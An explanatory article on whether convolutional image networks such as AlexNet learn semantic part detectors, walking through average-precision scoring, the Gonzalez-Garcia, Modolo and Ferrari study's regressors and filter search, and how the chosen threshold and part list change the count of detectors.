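# Part detectors in convolutional image networks and the thresholds that define them

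## What is a part detector, and how is one scored?

A convolutional network is a type of artificial neural network that passes an image through a series of layers to produce an answer, such as "bicycle" or "kitchen". Each layer holds a set of small learned pattern-matchers called filters. Some filters in the later layers respond strongly wherever a photograph shows a wheel, a head or a leg, even though the people who trained the network gave it only the name of the object or scene in each picture. Researchers call such a filter a part detector if its responses locate the part well enough, and they also use the term for groups of filters that do so jointly. These parts are semantic parts, which are regions of an object that people have a word for. Whether a filter or group qualifies depends a good deal on how researchers measure its accuracy in locating the part.

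### From pixels to feature maps

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights. The network lays the block over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result, called an activation, is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights and low or zero elsewhere. The network then moves the block a few pixels and repeats the calculation. Because it uses the same weights at every position, one filter produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows roughly where in the image the pattern occurs. The next layer takes the stack of feature maps as its input, so its filters match combinations of the patterns detected by the previous layer.

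Much of the research on part detectors uses AlexNet, which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton designed to sort photographs into 1,000 classes (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). A variant of it won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The correct class was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. AlexNet has five convolutional layers. The first has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours (363 weights) and moving in steps of four pixels. The fifth has 256 filters. After some layers, a pooling step shrinks the feature maps by keeping only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and by the fifth layer each map measures just 13 by 13. Three fully connected layers, in which every neuron draws on the whole of the layer before, then convert the last maps into 1,000 class probabilities.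 Deeper networks soon overtook AlexNet in accuracy, but it became the standard network for studying part detectors because it is small and freely available.

An activation on a 13-by-13 map has to correspond to somewhere in the photograph. Its receptive field is the image region that can influence it, and this region widens from layer to layer because each activation draws on a patch of the layer below. According to *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), the receptive field at the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers measures 195 by 195 pixels in a 227-by-227 input. That is about three quarters of the image, which would make a filter nearly useless for locating a wheel.

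In practice, most of that region hardly matters. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) took the images that most strongly activated a unit (any single internal variable of a network) and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a small random patch covering a different spot in every copy. They recorded how much each patch changed the activation, then averaged the results into a map of the unit's sensitivity. For the version of AlexNet that classifies objects, the sensitive area at the last convolutional stage was about 70 pixels on a side, roughly a tenth of the image. A part such as an ear can be much smaller than that, so the map shows only roughly where the unit is responding.

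### Detectors that nobody asked for

The weights start out random. Training then adjusts them over 1.2 million photographs to raise the probability of the correct label. Each photograph has one label for the whole image, with no information about where the object or its parts, such as wheels, are located.

If a filter nevertheless learns to respond to wheels, researchers say that a wheel detector has emerged. Zhou and colleagues use the word this way for object detectors, such as a unit for lamps that they found in a network trained only to tell apart bedrooms, restaurants and other scenes. The same idea underlies a popular account of how image networks work. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects small arrangements of edges, a third that "may assemble motifs into larger combinations" corresponding to parts of familiar objects, and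 later layers that detect the objects. A textbook chapter, Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, gives a similar account without the "may", stating that the deeper layers of AlexNet compose edges and colour blobs into textures, parts and object categories.

Training doesn't guarantee that filters will match the parts people name. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a mouth, a nose and two eyes are the obvious parts of a face because people have words for them, but different parts may matter most for recognition. Many ways of dividing up an object could support recognition equally well. For example, a filter might detect the lower rim of a tyre and the strip of road beneath it, and the network might classify cars as accurately as it would with a filter for whole wheels.

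### Evidence from looking

The claim that parts emerge was first based on pictures. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, trained a close relative of AlexNet and devised a way to project a single activation back to the pixels that caused it. They set every other activation in the layer to zero, then worked backward through the network, returning each pooled value to its original position, removing negative values and applying the same filters transposed. The output looks like a fragment of the original photograph in which the structures that drove the activation stand out.

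They displayed the nine strongest activations across a validation set for each of a random selection of filters. In the fourth layer, one filter's nine images were dog faces and another's were birds' legs. The fifth layer contained filters for whole dogs and for keyboards. The nine image patches for another fifth-layer filter seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

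Zeiler and Fergus also ran a small test of whether the network responds similarly to the same part in different images. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, masked the left eye in each, and compared the directions in which a layer's activations changed. They did the same for the right eye, the nose and random patches. In layer 5, the disagreement between images was 0.067 to 0.079 for the eyes and nose, against 0.107 for random patches, so masking an eye or the nose had a more consistent effect. By layer 7 the difference had almost vanished (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). They concluded only that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence", and five images could not support a much stronger claim. The test also used all of a layer's activations together, so its results are not evidence that any one filter detects eyes.

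The other work that later authors credit with the claim supports it less directly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) studies class scores, the network's final outputs, rather than convolutional filters. One of its techniques starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels to maximize the score for a class such as "goose", with a penalty on extreme pixel values. The other takes a real photograph and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel; the pixels with the largest gradients form a saliency map. As the paper notes, such a map can highlight only one distinctive region of an object. The map shows where the evidence for a class lies, but not that a filter inside the network represents that region, and the paper makes no claim about wheels or legs.

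*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* displays the top 16 activations for several units at the end of AlexNet's convolutional layers. One unit has high activations for both dog faces and arrays of dots, and the pictures alone aren't enough to decide whether it is a dog-face detector. A 2018 review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, identifies subjective interpretation as a major limitation of visualisation methods in general, since it usually relies on visual inspection by the people who invented the method. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) made the same criticism about parts in particular, and set out to replace visual inspection with counting. Even if a filter's nine strongest responses are all to dog faces, we don't know how many other dog faces it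 missed or what else activates it more weakly.

### Counting hits and misses

To score a filter as a part detector, researchers need images in which people have marked every instance of the part, usually with a box. They also need to convert the filter's feature map into boxes, with the activation as each box's score. They can then use the object detection rules made standard by the PASCAL VOC challenge, a yearly image recognition competition.

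A detected box rarely matches a marked box exactly, so scoring requires a measure of overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a wheel fills a box of 40 by 40 pixels and the detector draws a box of 60 by 60 around it. The shared area is 1,600 pixels, the total is 3,600, and the IoU is 0.44. Everingham, Eslami, Van Gool and colleagues explain in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that the challenge required an IoU above 0.5, so this box would fail. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues accept 0.4 for parts, so it would pass under their rule.

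A box that overlaps a marked part sufficiently is a true positive. Any other box is a false positive, and so is a second box on a part that the detector has already found. A marked part that no box finds is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

- precision = true positives / all detections
- recall = true positives / all marked parts

In this example, three photographs contain five visible wheels: two on a bicycle, two on a car and one on a motorcycle whose other wheel is behind a wall. Detector A returns ten boxes. The table ranks them by score and gives the precision and recall for each box together with all those ranked above it, using an overlap threshold of 0.4.

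| Rank | What the box covers | Verdict | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bicycle, front wheel | correct | 1/1 = 100% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 2 | Bicycle, rear wheel | correct | 2/2 = 100% | 2/5 = 40% |
| 3 | Bicycle, front wheel again | false | 2/3 = 67% | 40% |
| 4 | Car, front wheel (IoU 0.44) | correct | 3/4 = 75% | 3/5 = 60% |
| 5 | Car headlight | false | 3/5 = 60% | 60% |
| 6 | Round road sign | false | 3/6 = 50% | 60% |
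| 7 | Motorcycle wheel | correct | 4/7 = 57% | 4/5 = 80% |
| 8 | Clock on a wall | false | 4/8 = 50% | 80% |
| 9 | Patch of road | false | 4/9 = 44% | 80% |
| 10 | Car door mirror | false | 4/10 = 40% | 80% |

As the list gets longer, recall can only rise, while precision tends to fall. Any cutoff is arbitrary, so average precision (AP) summarises the whole list. The simplest way to calculate AP is to take the precision at each rank where a new wheel appears, use zero for any wheel the detector never finds, and average over all the wheels. Detector A never finds the car's rear wheel, so its AP is (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.57 + 0) / 5 = 0.66, or 66 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. The mean AP over many parts is called mAP.

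A false positive lowers AP only if it outranks a correct box, so the clock, the road and the mirror at the bottom of the list do not lower detector A's AP. A filter with perfect precision can still score low. One that found only the two bicycle wheels would have an AP of 40. AP also depends on the overlap rule, even when the filter stays the same. With the overlap threshold at 0.5, the loose box at rank 4 becomes a false positive, recall drops to 60% and AP falls from 66 to 49.

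The method of averaging has also changed. Until 2009 the PASCAL challenge sampled precision at eleven fixed levels of recall, from 0 to 100%, taking at each level the best precision at that recall or higher. Detector A would score 69 under that rule. From 2010 the organisers used every point on the curve instead. The older rule was too crude to separate methods with low AP, as Everingham and colleagues explain, and most part detectors have low AP.

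Detector B returns 40 boxes for the same three photographs. It finds the same four wheels as detector A, so its recall is also 80%, but they appear at ranks 5, 12, 20 and 32. Its precision at those ranks is 20%, 17%, 15% and 12.5%, which gives an AP of 13. Detector B produced 36 false positives, compared with six for detector A.

Detector B finds four out of five wheels, but nine out of ten of its boxes are on something else. Whether it counts as a wheel detector depends on which of two criteria from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues is used. Under instance coverage, a part is covered when recall exceeds 50%, regardless of false positives, and B passes as easily as A. Under the other criterion, AP must exceed 30, and only A passes. The choice also matters for real filters. In their AlexNet, 71 of 105 parts pass on coverage and 34 pass on AP.

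## How is a convolutional filter tested as a detector of a part?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues turned each filter's activations into boxes so that they could compute its average precision (AP). They also adjusted the test in the filters' favor, because they wanted to find any part detectors in the network. These adjustments account for most of the final scores. One adjustment moves and resizes the boxes, which lets a filter that covers only 11 by 11 pixels score well as a detector of horse torsos.

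### The annotated parts

The annotations come from PASCAL-Part, a dataset that Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Detect What You Can*. They needed photographs with heads, torsos and legs marked because they were trying to detect animals, whose bodies bend so much that a template for the whole animal often fails. The dataset outlines parts pixel by pixel in about 10,000 training and validation photographs from the 2010 PASCAL VOC challenge. Four of the challenge's 20 object classes (boats, chairs, dining tables and sofas) have no consistent set of parts, so for these classes the dataset outlines only the whole object.

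Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used the photographs in the training set, fitted a box around each outlined part and simplified the labels. They treated the front-left and back-left wheels of a car as examples of one part, and merged the upper and lower arm into one part. They dropped parts that averaged 15 pixels or less across, such as eyebrows, and parts with ten or fewer examples, such as the bicycle headlight, which had one. This left 105 parts in 16 object classes, with parts counted separately for each class, so a car wheel and a bicycle wheel are two parts.

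The list of parts doesn't always match what people would call a part. It includes the left side of a bus, which is a viewpoint, but omits a car's door handle, so a filter that responded perfectly to door handles would not be counted as a part detector.

### From a peak to a box

The main network in the study is a version of AlexNet trained first on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and then fine-tuned, or trained further, to detect the 20 PASCAL object classes from boxes drawn around whole objects. It never received part labels, so any part detectors in it emerged on their own, but the boxes gave it more information about location than image labels alone would have.

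Suppose the part is a bicycle wheel and the filter is one of the 256 in layer 5. The researchers cropped each bicycle along its annotated box, with a narrow margin, and stretched the crop to the network's fixed input size of 227 by 227 pixels. The filter produced a 13-by-13 feature map for each crop. Every local maximum on the map, however weak, counted as a detection, and its activation was the detection's score.

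Setting no minimum activation avoids one arbitrary threshold. The many weak peaks that result have little effect on average precision (AP), because most of them rank near the bottom. An additional peak can raise instance coverage but not lower it.

Each detection also needs a box. The obvious choice is the receptive field, but within a layer this is always a square of the same size. In a nearly identical network, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) report in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* that it measures 11 pixels on a side in the first layer and 163 in the fifth. (The pooling step after layer 5 widens it to the 195 pixels mentioned earlier.)

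Neither size suits most parts. A part inside a 163-pixel square has to fill 40% of it to reach an IoU of 0.4, so it must be at least about 103 by 103 pixels, or a fifth of the crop. A cat's ear would usually be too small, even if the peak lay exactly on it. In the first layer, the boxes are too small for most parts, because an 11-pixel square can match only parts of up to about 17 by 17 pixels.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore trained a linear regressor, a formula that predicts numbers from weighted sums of its inputs, for every pairing of a filter with a part. For layer 5 alone that makes 26,880 regressors. Each one takes eleven inputs for a given peak:

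- the horizontal and vertical position of the receptive field's centre in the crop
- the nine activations in the 3-by-3 neighbourhood around the peak

It has four outputs:

- the horizontal and vertical distance to move the centre of the box
- the new width and the new height

The size of the receptive field isn't an input, because it is the same for every peak in a layer.

To train a regressor, the researchers paired a peak with an annotated part whenever the centre of its receptive field fell inside the part's box. Each pair supplies a target value for each output, such as the distance from the peak's position to the true centre or the true width. For each of the four outputs, they then found the eleven weights *w* that minimise

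Σₖ aₖ (tₖ − w · γₖ)²

*k* indexes the training pairs, tₖ is the target, γₖ is the list of eleven inputs and aₖ is the activation at the peak. Without aₖ this would be ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared error. Multiplying by aₖ makes an error at a peak of height 10 count ten times as much as the same error at a peak of height 1, so the strongest responses have the most influence on the fit.

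For example, a peak might be centred at (90, 140), in pixels from the left and top of the crop, on a wheel whose true box is 80 pixels wide, 100 high and centred at (70, 150). The four regression targets are the offsets −20 and +10, the width 80 and the height 100. Without regression, the 163-pixel square contains the whole wheel but has an IoU of only 0.30, so it fails. If the regressor predicts −14, +10, 84 and 100, the new box has an IoU of 0.86 and passes.

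Two peaks on the same wheel can produce almost identical boxes. Non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and discards others that overlap it too much. The remaining boxes are scored as described earlier, and a box counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.4. That threshold comes from Chen and colleagues, who used 40% overlap to judge whether their system had located an animal's head, torso or legs.

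Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues justify the regressor by noting that a filter can respond reliably to a part without being centred on it. For instance, a filter might always peak at the bottom of a wheel. They argue that if the distance and the size are consistent, the filter should count as a detector, and that failing it because its receptive field is the wrong shape would be unfair.

This is reasonable, but the regressor can do more than correct a consistent offset. It learns only from peaks that lie on the part, yet the researchers apply it to every peak, so a response to the saddle also produces a wheel-shaped box. Because the peak's position is an input, the regressor can also learn where in the crop the part usually is. For example, a weight of −1 on the horizontal position would cancel the peak's horizontal position, so the box's horizontal location would depend only on the other inputs.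 The filter would then contribute much less to the location than it appears to.

### Searching for combinations

A single filter may respond to wheels from only some angles or at some sizes, so the researchers also looked for groups of filters that detect a part together. They represented a group from layer 5 as a string of 256 binary digits, with a 1 for each filter included. They combined the boxes from all the filters in a group and used the AP of the combined list to measure the group's quality.

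There are about 10⁷⁷ possible strings, too many to try them all, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. It starts with 200 random strings in which each digit has a 2% chance of being 1, so the average starting group has about five filters. The algorithm computes the AP of every string and selects strings for the next generation, favouring those with a higher AP. It then recombines pairs of them with probability 0.7 and makes random changes with probability 0.3. Over 100 generations, it evaluates at most about 20,000 groups.

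A search like this is not guaranteed to find the best group. The researchers checked its stability only for car wheels, running it ten times from different random starts. The AP was stable, averaging 39.42 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The number of filters varied more, averaging 16 with a standard deviation of 2.7.

### A test that favours the filters

Besides the regressor and the search, the cropping and the network's earlier training also help a filter detect parts. Cropping each photograph to an annotated object removes most of the background, where a filter could have produced false positives. It also puts parts in predictable places, since every bicycle fills the same square. The network's developers had already trained it on similar crops when they fine-tuned it for object detection. They used the PASCAL 2012 training set, which contains all the 2010 training photographs used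 in the test.

The researchers deliberately chose these conditions, which make low scores more convincing. The best layer-5 filter for a bicycle's chainwheel has an AP of 3.0, and the best combination the genetic algorithm found reaches only 3.6. A filter that can't locate chainwheels in familiar photographs, with the background removed and a regressor to correct its boxes, is unlikely to locate them under harder conditions.

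High scores are harder to interpret, because they may come partly from the regressors and filter combinations rather than from the individual filters. The study describes no separate set of photographs for checking the regressors and combinations after fitting them. This probably matters little for common parts, since a regressor with 44 weights can't memorise thousands of boxes. But for a part with barely more than ten annotated examples, each output has eleven adjustable weights, and the genetic algorithm can then choose whichever group of filters happens to suit those few photographs. Some of the AP could disappear on new photographs.

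Fine-tuning seems to have made little difference. In layer 5, a version of AlexNet trained only to classify whole images reaches a mAP of 23.2, compared with 24.2 for the fine-tuned version. The researchers didn't measure the effect of the crops in the same way.

### What the regressor and the search contribute

The study has direct comparisons for the regressor and the filter combinations. The table gives the mAP over all 105 parts for layer 5 of the fine-tuned network.

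| Filters | Boxes | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Best single filter for each part | receptive fields | 6.1 |
| Best single filter for each part | regressed | 19.0 |
| Combination chosen by the genetic algorithm | regressed | 24.2 |
| Same number of individually best filters | regressed | 18.8 |
| All 256 filters | regressed | 9.2 |

Regression triples the score. Without it, the filters can detect only large parts, such as the torsos of birds and cows, as expected from the size of the receptive field. A single filter with regression reaches an AP of 17.5 for cat ears, 16.7 for cow muzzles and 30.6 for human hair. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the receptive field is not enough without regression.

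Combining filters, about 19 per part, adds another 5.2 points on average. The gain is 17.1 points for cow heads and 17.0 for aeroplane bodies, but zero for human heads, where the algorithm selected only one filter.

Using all 256 filters gives less than half the score of using one, even though the full set includes every filter in the best combination and has at least as many chances to find each part. The score drops because each added filter also contributes false positives, which lower AP whenever they rank above correct boxes.

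The wheel example from earlier shows how large the effect can be. Detector A found four of the five wheels and had an AP of 66. Suppose a second filter finds the missing wheel but also responds to three dark windows, with higher activations than any of detector A's. The combined list begins with three false positives, and detector A's ten boxes move down to ranks 4 to 13. If the new wheel comes last, at rank 14, recall rises from 80% to 100% while AP falls from 66 to 37.

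This can easily happen with real filters, because the combined list uses raw activations as scores and the method as described does not put different filters on a common scale. A filter with generally high activations can therefore fill the top of the list with false detections, even if another filter's weaker responses are much more reliable.

Combining only the individually best filters for each part didn't improve detection either. With the same number of filters as the genetic algorithm had chosen, the mAP was 18.8, compared with 19.0 for a single filter. The top filters often responded to the same views of the part, so adding more of them found few new examples but added false positives. In one photograph of a car, they located two wheels but failed to fit a tight box around a third, smaller one, which the genetic algorithm's combination located correctly. On average, 57% of the filters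 in the algorithm's combinations were not among the individually best ones. A filter that performs less well alone can still improve a combination if it finds examples the others miss and its errors rank low enough.

### How well can a first-layer filter do?

First-layer filters cover too little of the crop to represent a torso. Their AP for cow and horse torsos is zero without regression, but the results are very different when regression is used.

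| Part | Best layer-1 filter (AP) | Best layer-5 filter (AP) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle, body | 73.0 | 81.0 |
| Horse, torso | 48.7 | 65.2 |
| Cow, torso | 43.1 | 65.2 |
| Cat, head | 16.8 | 53.9 |
| Bicycle, wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 |
| Person, head | 6.6 | 58.2 |
| Mean over 105 parts | 9.0 | 19.0 |

A single first-layer filter scores 73.0 for the body of a bottle. The average first-layer score, 9.0, is also higher than the 6.1 for layer-5 filters without regression. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the torso scores to the regressor, which enlarges the tiny receptive fields, but they don't use the first layer as a baseline for the scores of deeper layers.

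If a part fills at least 40% of the crop, a detector can pass the overlap test without using the image, by drawing a box around the entire crop. The body of a bottle, for example, makes up nearly the whole object, and so nearly the whole crop. The regressor can do better than that by learning the part's usual size and position. A first-layer filter may have peaks all over the bottle, but if the regressor turns them into nearly the same large box, non-maximum suppression will remove most of the duplicates. This leaves a single box in the right place, which looks like a successful detection.

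A longer results table in Gonzalez-Garcia's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection*, covers 46 of the parts. For six of them, one first-layer filter exceeds an AP of 30, the study's threshold for a part detector: the body of the bottle and the torsos of the horse, sheep, cow, cat and bird, all large parts. For these parts, an AP above 30 in layer 5 is therefore weak evidence that the network has a filter for the part.

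The results for wheels and heads are much more convincing. These parts take up less of the crop, and a bicycle usually has two wheels, so one box of typical size in a typical place can't find them all. The best layer-5 filter for human heads scores 58.2, nearly nine times the score of the best first-layer filter. The difference between the two layers' best filters is 43 points for bicycle wheels, but only 8 for bottle bodies.

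Subtracting the first-layer score does not, however, isolate the filter's own contribution. First-layer filters also respond to the image, and a peak at the edge of a dark horse against a pale field carries some information about where the horse is. Equal gains in AP may not be equally hard to achieve either, since raising it from 73 to 81 may be harder than raising it from 14 to 22. And the layer-5 figure is the best of 256 filters, while the first-layer figure is the best of 96, so selection alone gives layer 5 a small advantage.

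Other experiments confirm that position within an object's box is a strong cue. Long and colleagues predicted the locations of keypoints, such as a cat's left eye or nose, inside annotated boxes. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a tenth of the box's longer side. Using SIFT, a hand-designed description of local image patterns, they achieved 15.7% accuracy. Adding a preference for the place where the keypoint lay in the most similar training picture raised accuracy to 28.4%. Replacing SIFT with layer-5 features from their AlexNet-type network, while keeping the same preference, raised it to 42.5%. The gain from adding the preference somewhat overstates the value of location, because the researchers used the trained network to choose the similar picture, which would tend to show the animal in a similar pose.

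Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, who ran the filter study, later used the same regularity to build a dedicated part detector. *Objects as context for detecting their semantic parts* (2017) describes the detector, which includes a module that predicts where each part should be within the object. Gonzalez-Garcia's thesis gives the example of a car in profile, whose wheels tend to be small, roughly square and near the lower corners of its box. Adding the object's appearance, its class and the expected locations of its parts improved mAP by 5 points over a detector that used only the local appearance of each part. Position is an explicit input to this detector, whereas the regressor in the filter study can also use position but the resulting AP is attributed to the filter.

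One could separate the two directly by repeating the whole procedure, including the regressors and the genetic algorithm, on an AlexNet with random weights. Any remaining AP would come from the crops, the regressors and the basic structure of a convolutional network. One could also remove the nine activations from the regressor's inputs, or draw the average box for each part in every crop. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports such a control. The researchers trained the network that their tables label "scratch" on the PASCAL photographs, starting from random weights, so it doesn't serve as an untrained control.

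Later work on whole objects shows why an untrained control could matter. In *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, Cao and Wu (2021) used ResNet-50, a much deeper convolutional network, with random weights. They added up its final feature maps, marked the positions where the total was above average and used these to draw a box around the object. The box had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated one in 48.2% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 51.9% for the same network after training. On a dataset of bird photographs, the figures were 41.8% with random weights and 44.8% after training.

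Cao and Wu suggest that plain backgrounds contain less texture than objects, so more activations there become zero as the image passes through the layers. In support of this, they found that accuracy on ImageNet dropped to 36.6% when they used the arctangent, a smooth function, instead of the function that sets negative values to zero. They also point out that a box around the whole picture is a strong baseline on these datasets, since many of the pictures show one prominent object.

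Cao and Wu's result doesn't show how much of the 57.1 AP for bicycle wheels would remain in a network with random weights. They combined all the feature maps instead of testing filters one at a time, and finding an object against its background is easier than finding a wheel within a bicycle. The first-layer score of 14.2 suggests that most of the wheel score would be lost, but most of the score for the body of a bottle might remain.

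## How many parts emerge, and how far does the threshold decide the count?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues turned their scores into a yes-or-no answer for each part. In layer 5 of the AlexNet fine-tuned for object detection, 34 of the 105 parts have a combination of filters with an average precision (AP) above 30. When the researchers instead required a combination to find more than half of a part's annotated examples, 71 parts passed with the same filters, photographs and boxes.

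### Why the two counts differ

False positives lower AP if they outrank correct boxes but don't affect instance coverage, so two parts with similar coverage can have very different AP. Gonzalez-Garcia reports in his thesis that the filter combinations for car doors and bicycle wheels both find as many as 80% of the examples, but the AP is 63.2 for the wheels and only 24.0 for the doors.

Dividing AP by recall gives the approximate precision at the ranks where the filters find a new example, because AP counts a missed example as zero. This precision is 79% for bicycle wheels (63.2 / 0.8) and 30% for car doors, which means more than two wrong car-door boxes for every right one. Both parts count as covered, but only the wheel has a detector when judged by AP.

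At least 37 parts are in the same position as the car door. The number could be slightly higher, because a part can also pass on AP but fail on coverage. A combination that found 40% of the examples without error would have an AP of 40 but a recall below 50%.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that the network has filter combinations that cover some parts well, but that "they do not fire exclusively on the part, making them weak part detectors". This is a fair description of the car door but fits the bicycle wheel less well. The two parts fall on opposite sides of a threshold the researchers chose, an AP of 30. They call it "a rather generous threshold" above which a part can be detected somewhat reliably, and give no further reason for choosing it.

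### Moving the cut-off

The main results table in the later version of the paper contains only 27 of the 105 parts, selected from seven object classes. The first version has a supplement with scores for every part, so the count can be repeated at other cut-offs. The table below gives these counts for layer 5, where each part's score is that of its best single filter plus the gain from combining filters. At a cut-off of 30 the total is 34, the same as the published figure.

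The third column leaves out ten parts for which a single first-layer filter has an AP above 30. A high layer-5 score is weak evidence of a detector for such parts, as explained in the previous section.

| AP must exceed | Parts that pass, of 105 | Without the ten first-layer parts | Parts that pass, of the 27 in the main table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | over 40 | over 30 | 14 |
| 30 | 34 | 24 | 10 |
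| 40 | 23 | 13 | 8 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | 6 |

A cut-off of 20 would add about a quarter to the count of 34, and a cut-off of 40 would remove about a third. The scores have no gap near 30 that would make it a natural cut-off. Human hair (30.6), the bird's head (30.3) and the right side of a car (30.1) pass by less than a point, while the horse's head (27.7) fails. The left side of a car has an AP of 34.5, so with a cut-off of 32 the network would count as having a detector for the left side but not the right.

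Small differences like these don't carry over reliably from one network to another. The researchers ran the same test on VGG16, a deeper network with 16 layers, also fine-tuned for object detection. In its last convolutional layer, the score for the horse's head rises to 38.1 and the score for human hair falls to 24.0, which reverses their order.

Some parts also have few examples. Gonzalez-Garcia lists 70 training examples for the right side of a train's front carriage, which passes with an AP of 34.4. Each example can contribute at most 1.4 points of AP, so a handful of different photographs would be enough to move the part below the threshold. Chance matters much less for human heads, which have 3,627 examples, but the count gives both parts equal weight.

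The count also depends on allowing combinations of filters, as the published figure of 34 parts at a threshold of 30 does. If only single filters count, that figure falls to 23, and the count in the main table falls from 10 of 27 parts to 7. The eleven parts that need a combination include the body of an aeroplane, whose score rises from 29.3 to 46.3 when filters are combined, and the heads of birds, cows and sheep.

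When comparing these results with the 59 parts that human judges found, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues contradict their own rule by including the aeroplane's stern among the parts that emerged. Its AP in layer 5 is 24.4, well below 30. Exactly 34 other parts exceed 30, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the count. The stern does exceed 30 in two of the other networks they tested, with an AP of 31.1 in the AlexNet trained only on whole-image labels and 38.1 in VGG16.

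Raising the cut-off from 30 to 50 leaves a larger share of the less convincing detectors. Of the 34 parts that pass at 30, ten also pass with a first-layer filter. These are the torsos of six animals, the body of a bottle, the leaves of a potted plant, the front carriage of a train and the screen of a television. All ten are large and still pass at 50, where they make up two thirds of the list. The other five parts that pass at 50 are the wheels of bicycles and motorbikes and the heads of cats, dogs and people.

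A threshold of 40 excludes the car wheel, which has an AP of 39.4 in layer 5 and 3.5 for the best first-layer filter. The wheel is still much better evidence of a learned part detector than the television screen, which scores 84.9 in layer 5 but already reaches 51.1 in the first layer.

### 105 parts or 123

The first version of the paper also reports detectors for 34 parts by AP and 71 by coverage, but out of 123 parts. The researchers later removed 18 parts that were very small or had very few examples. None of these had passed by either measure, so the counts stayed the same. With the same network, the share of parts with a detector rose from 28% to 32% by AP and from 58% to 68% by coverage.

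The removed parts include human eyes, ears, eyebrows, noses and mouths. There is a good argument for leaving them out. A 13-by-13 feature map divides the 227-pixel crop into cells about 17 pixels wide, and an eyebrow can fit inside one cell. A filter that responded to eyebrows would have difficulty producing a box that overlapped one sufficiently, so its failure would be weak evidence about what the network had learned. But there is also reason to count these parts when measuring what share of nameable parts have a detector in layer 5, because such a coarse map may be one reason small parts have none.

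The mean AP for the filter combinations falls from 27.3 in the first version to 24.2 in the later one, although removing parts that score close to zero should raise it. The two versions appear to calculate the mean differently. In the first version, the plain average of the 123 scores is about 21, but averaging the parts within each of the 16 object classes, and then averaging the classes, gives about 27. This method gives the television screen, the only part in its class, as much weight as all 13 human parts together. The later figure of 24.2 is close to a plain average over 105 parts, so the apparent decline has no meaning.

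The count also depends on how the dataset divides objects into parts. Nine of the 34 parts that pass are the front, left and right sides of buses, cars and trains, which are closer to viewpoints than to parts. The list of 105 has separate entries for the wheels of bicycles, motorbikes, cars and buses. The first three pass, and the bus wheel fails with 22.7. If the dataset had a single category for wheels, they would add one detector to the count instead of three, although the network's filters would be the same.

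Researchers still divide the same annotations in different ways. *Fine-Grained Image-Text Correspondence with Cost Aggregation for Open-Vocabulary Part Segmentation* (2025) and *PartConcepts* (2026) use Pascal-Part-116, a version designed for systems that outline parts when given their names. Its 116 parts include the tail of an aeroplane and the headlight of a bicycle, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed. A percentage of "PASCAL-Part parts" is hard to interpret without knowing which list it refers to.

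### Recall without a penalty

Instance coverage has a more basic weakness than an arbitrary cut-off, which is that a filter can improve its recall simply by responding in more places. Even the weakest peak produces a box, and the measure does not penalize wrong boxes.

If a peak only has to exceed its eight neighbours, a 13-by-13 map can hold up to 49 peaks, so a combination of 19 filters, the average size, could in principle produce 931 boxes for a single object. Real feature maps contain many zeros, and non-maximum suppression removes boxes that overlap too much, so the actual number will usually be far smaller. But the regressors give the boxes the part's typical size and shape, which makes an accidental match more likely.

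Boxes can achieve high instance coverage even when the method that generates them can't tell a wheel from an ear. In later work, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained the dedicated part detector described earlier on candidate boxes from Selective Search, which proposes regions likely to contain something without identifying what it is. With about 3,000 boxes per photograph, Selective Search located 71.4% of the annotated parts, even though the researchers required an IoU above 0.5 instead of 0.4.

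The filter combinations are much more selective than that, because the genetic algorithm chose them for their AP and so tended to reject filters that added many high-ranking false positives. The coverage criterion does not itself require this selectivity. If the algorithm had chosen combinations for their recall, the easiest strategy would have been to include almost every filter in the layer. This would probably have raised the number of parts covered, although using every filter greatly lowers AP.

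The problem extends beyond image parts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) examines measures of how well a concept matches a neuron's activity. One set of simulations starts with a neuron that matches a concept perfectly, then alters the concept's labels, either by removing correct ones or by adding false ones. A useful measure should fall in both cases. Precision and recall each fell by about 0.5 for one kind of alteration and did not change for the other. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is closely related to AP, fell by 0.25 to 0.50 in both cases.

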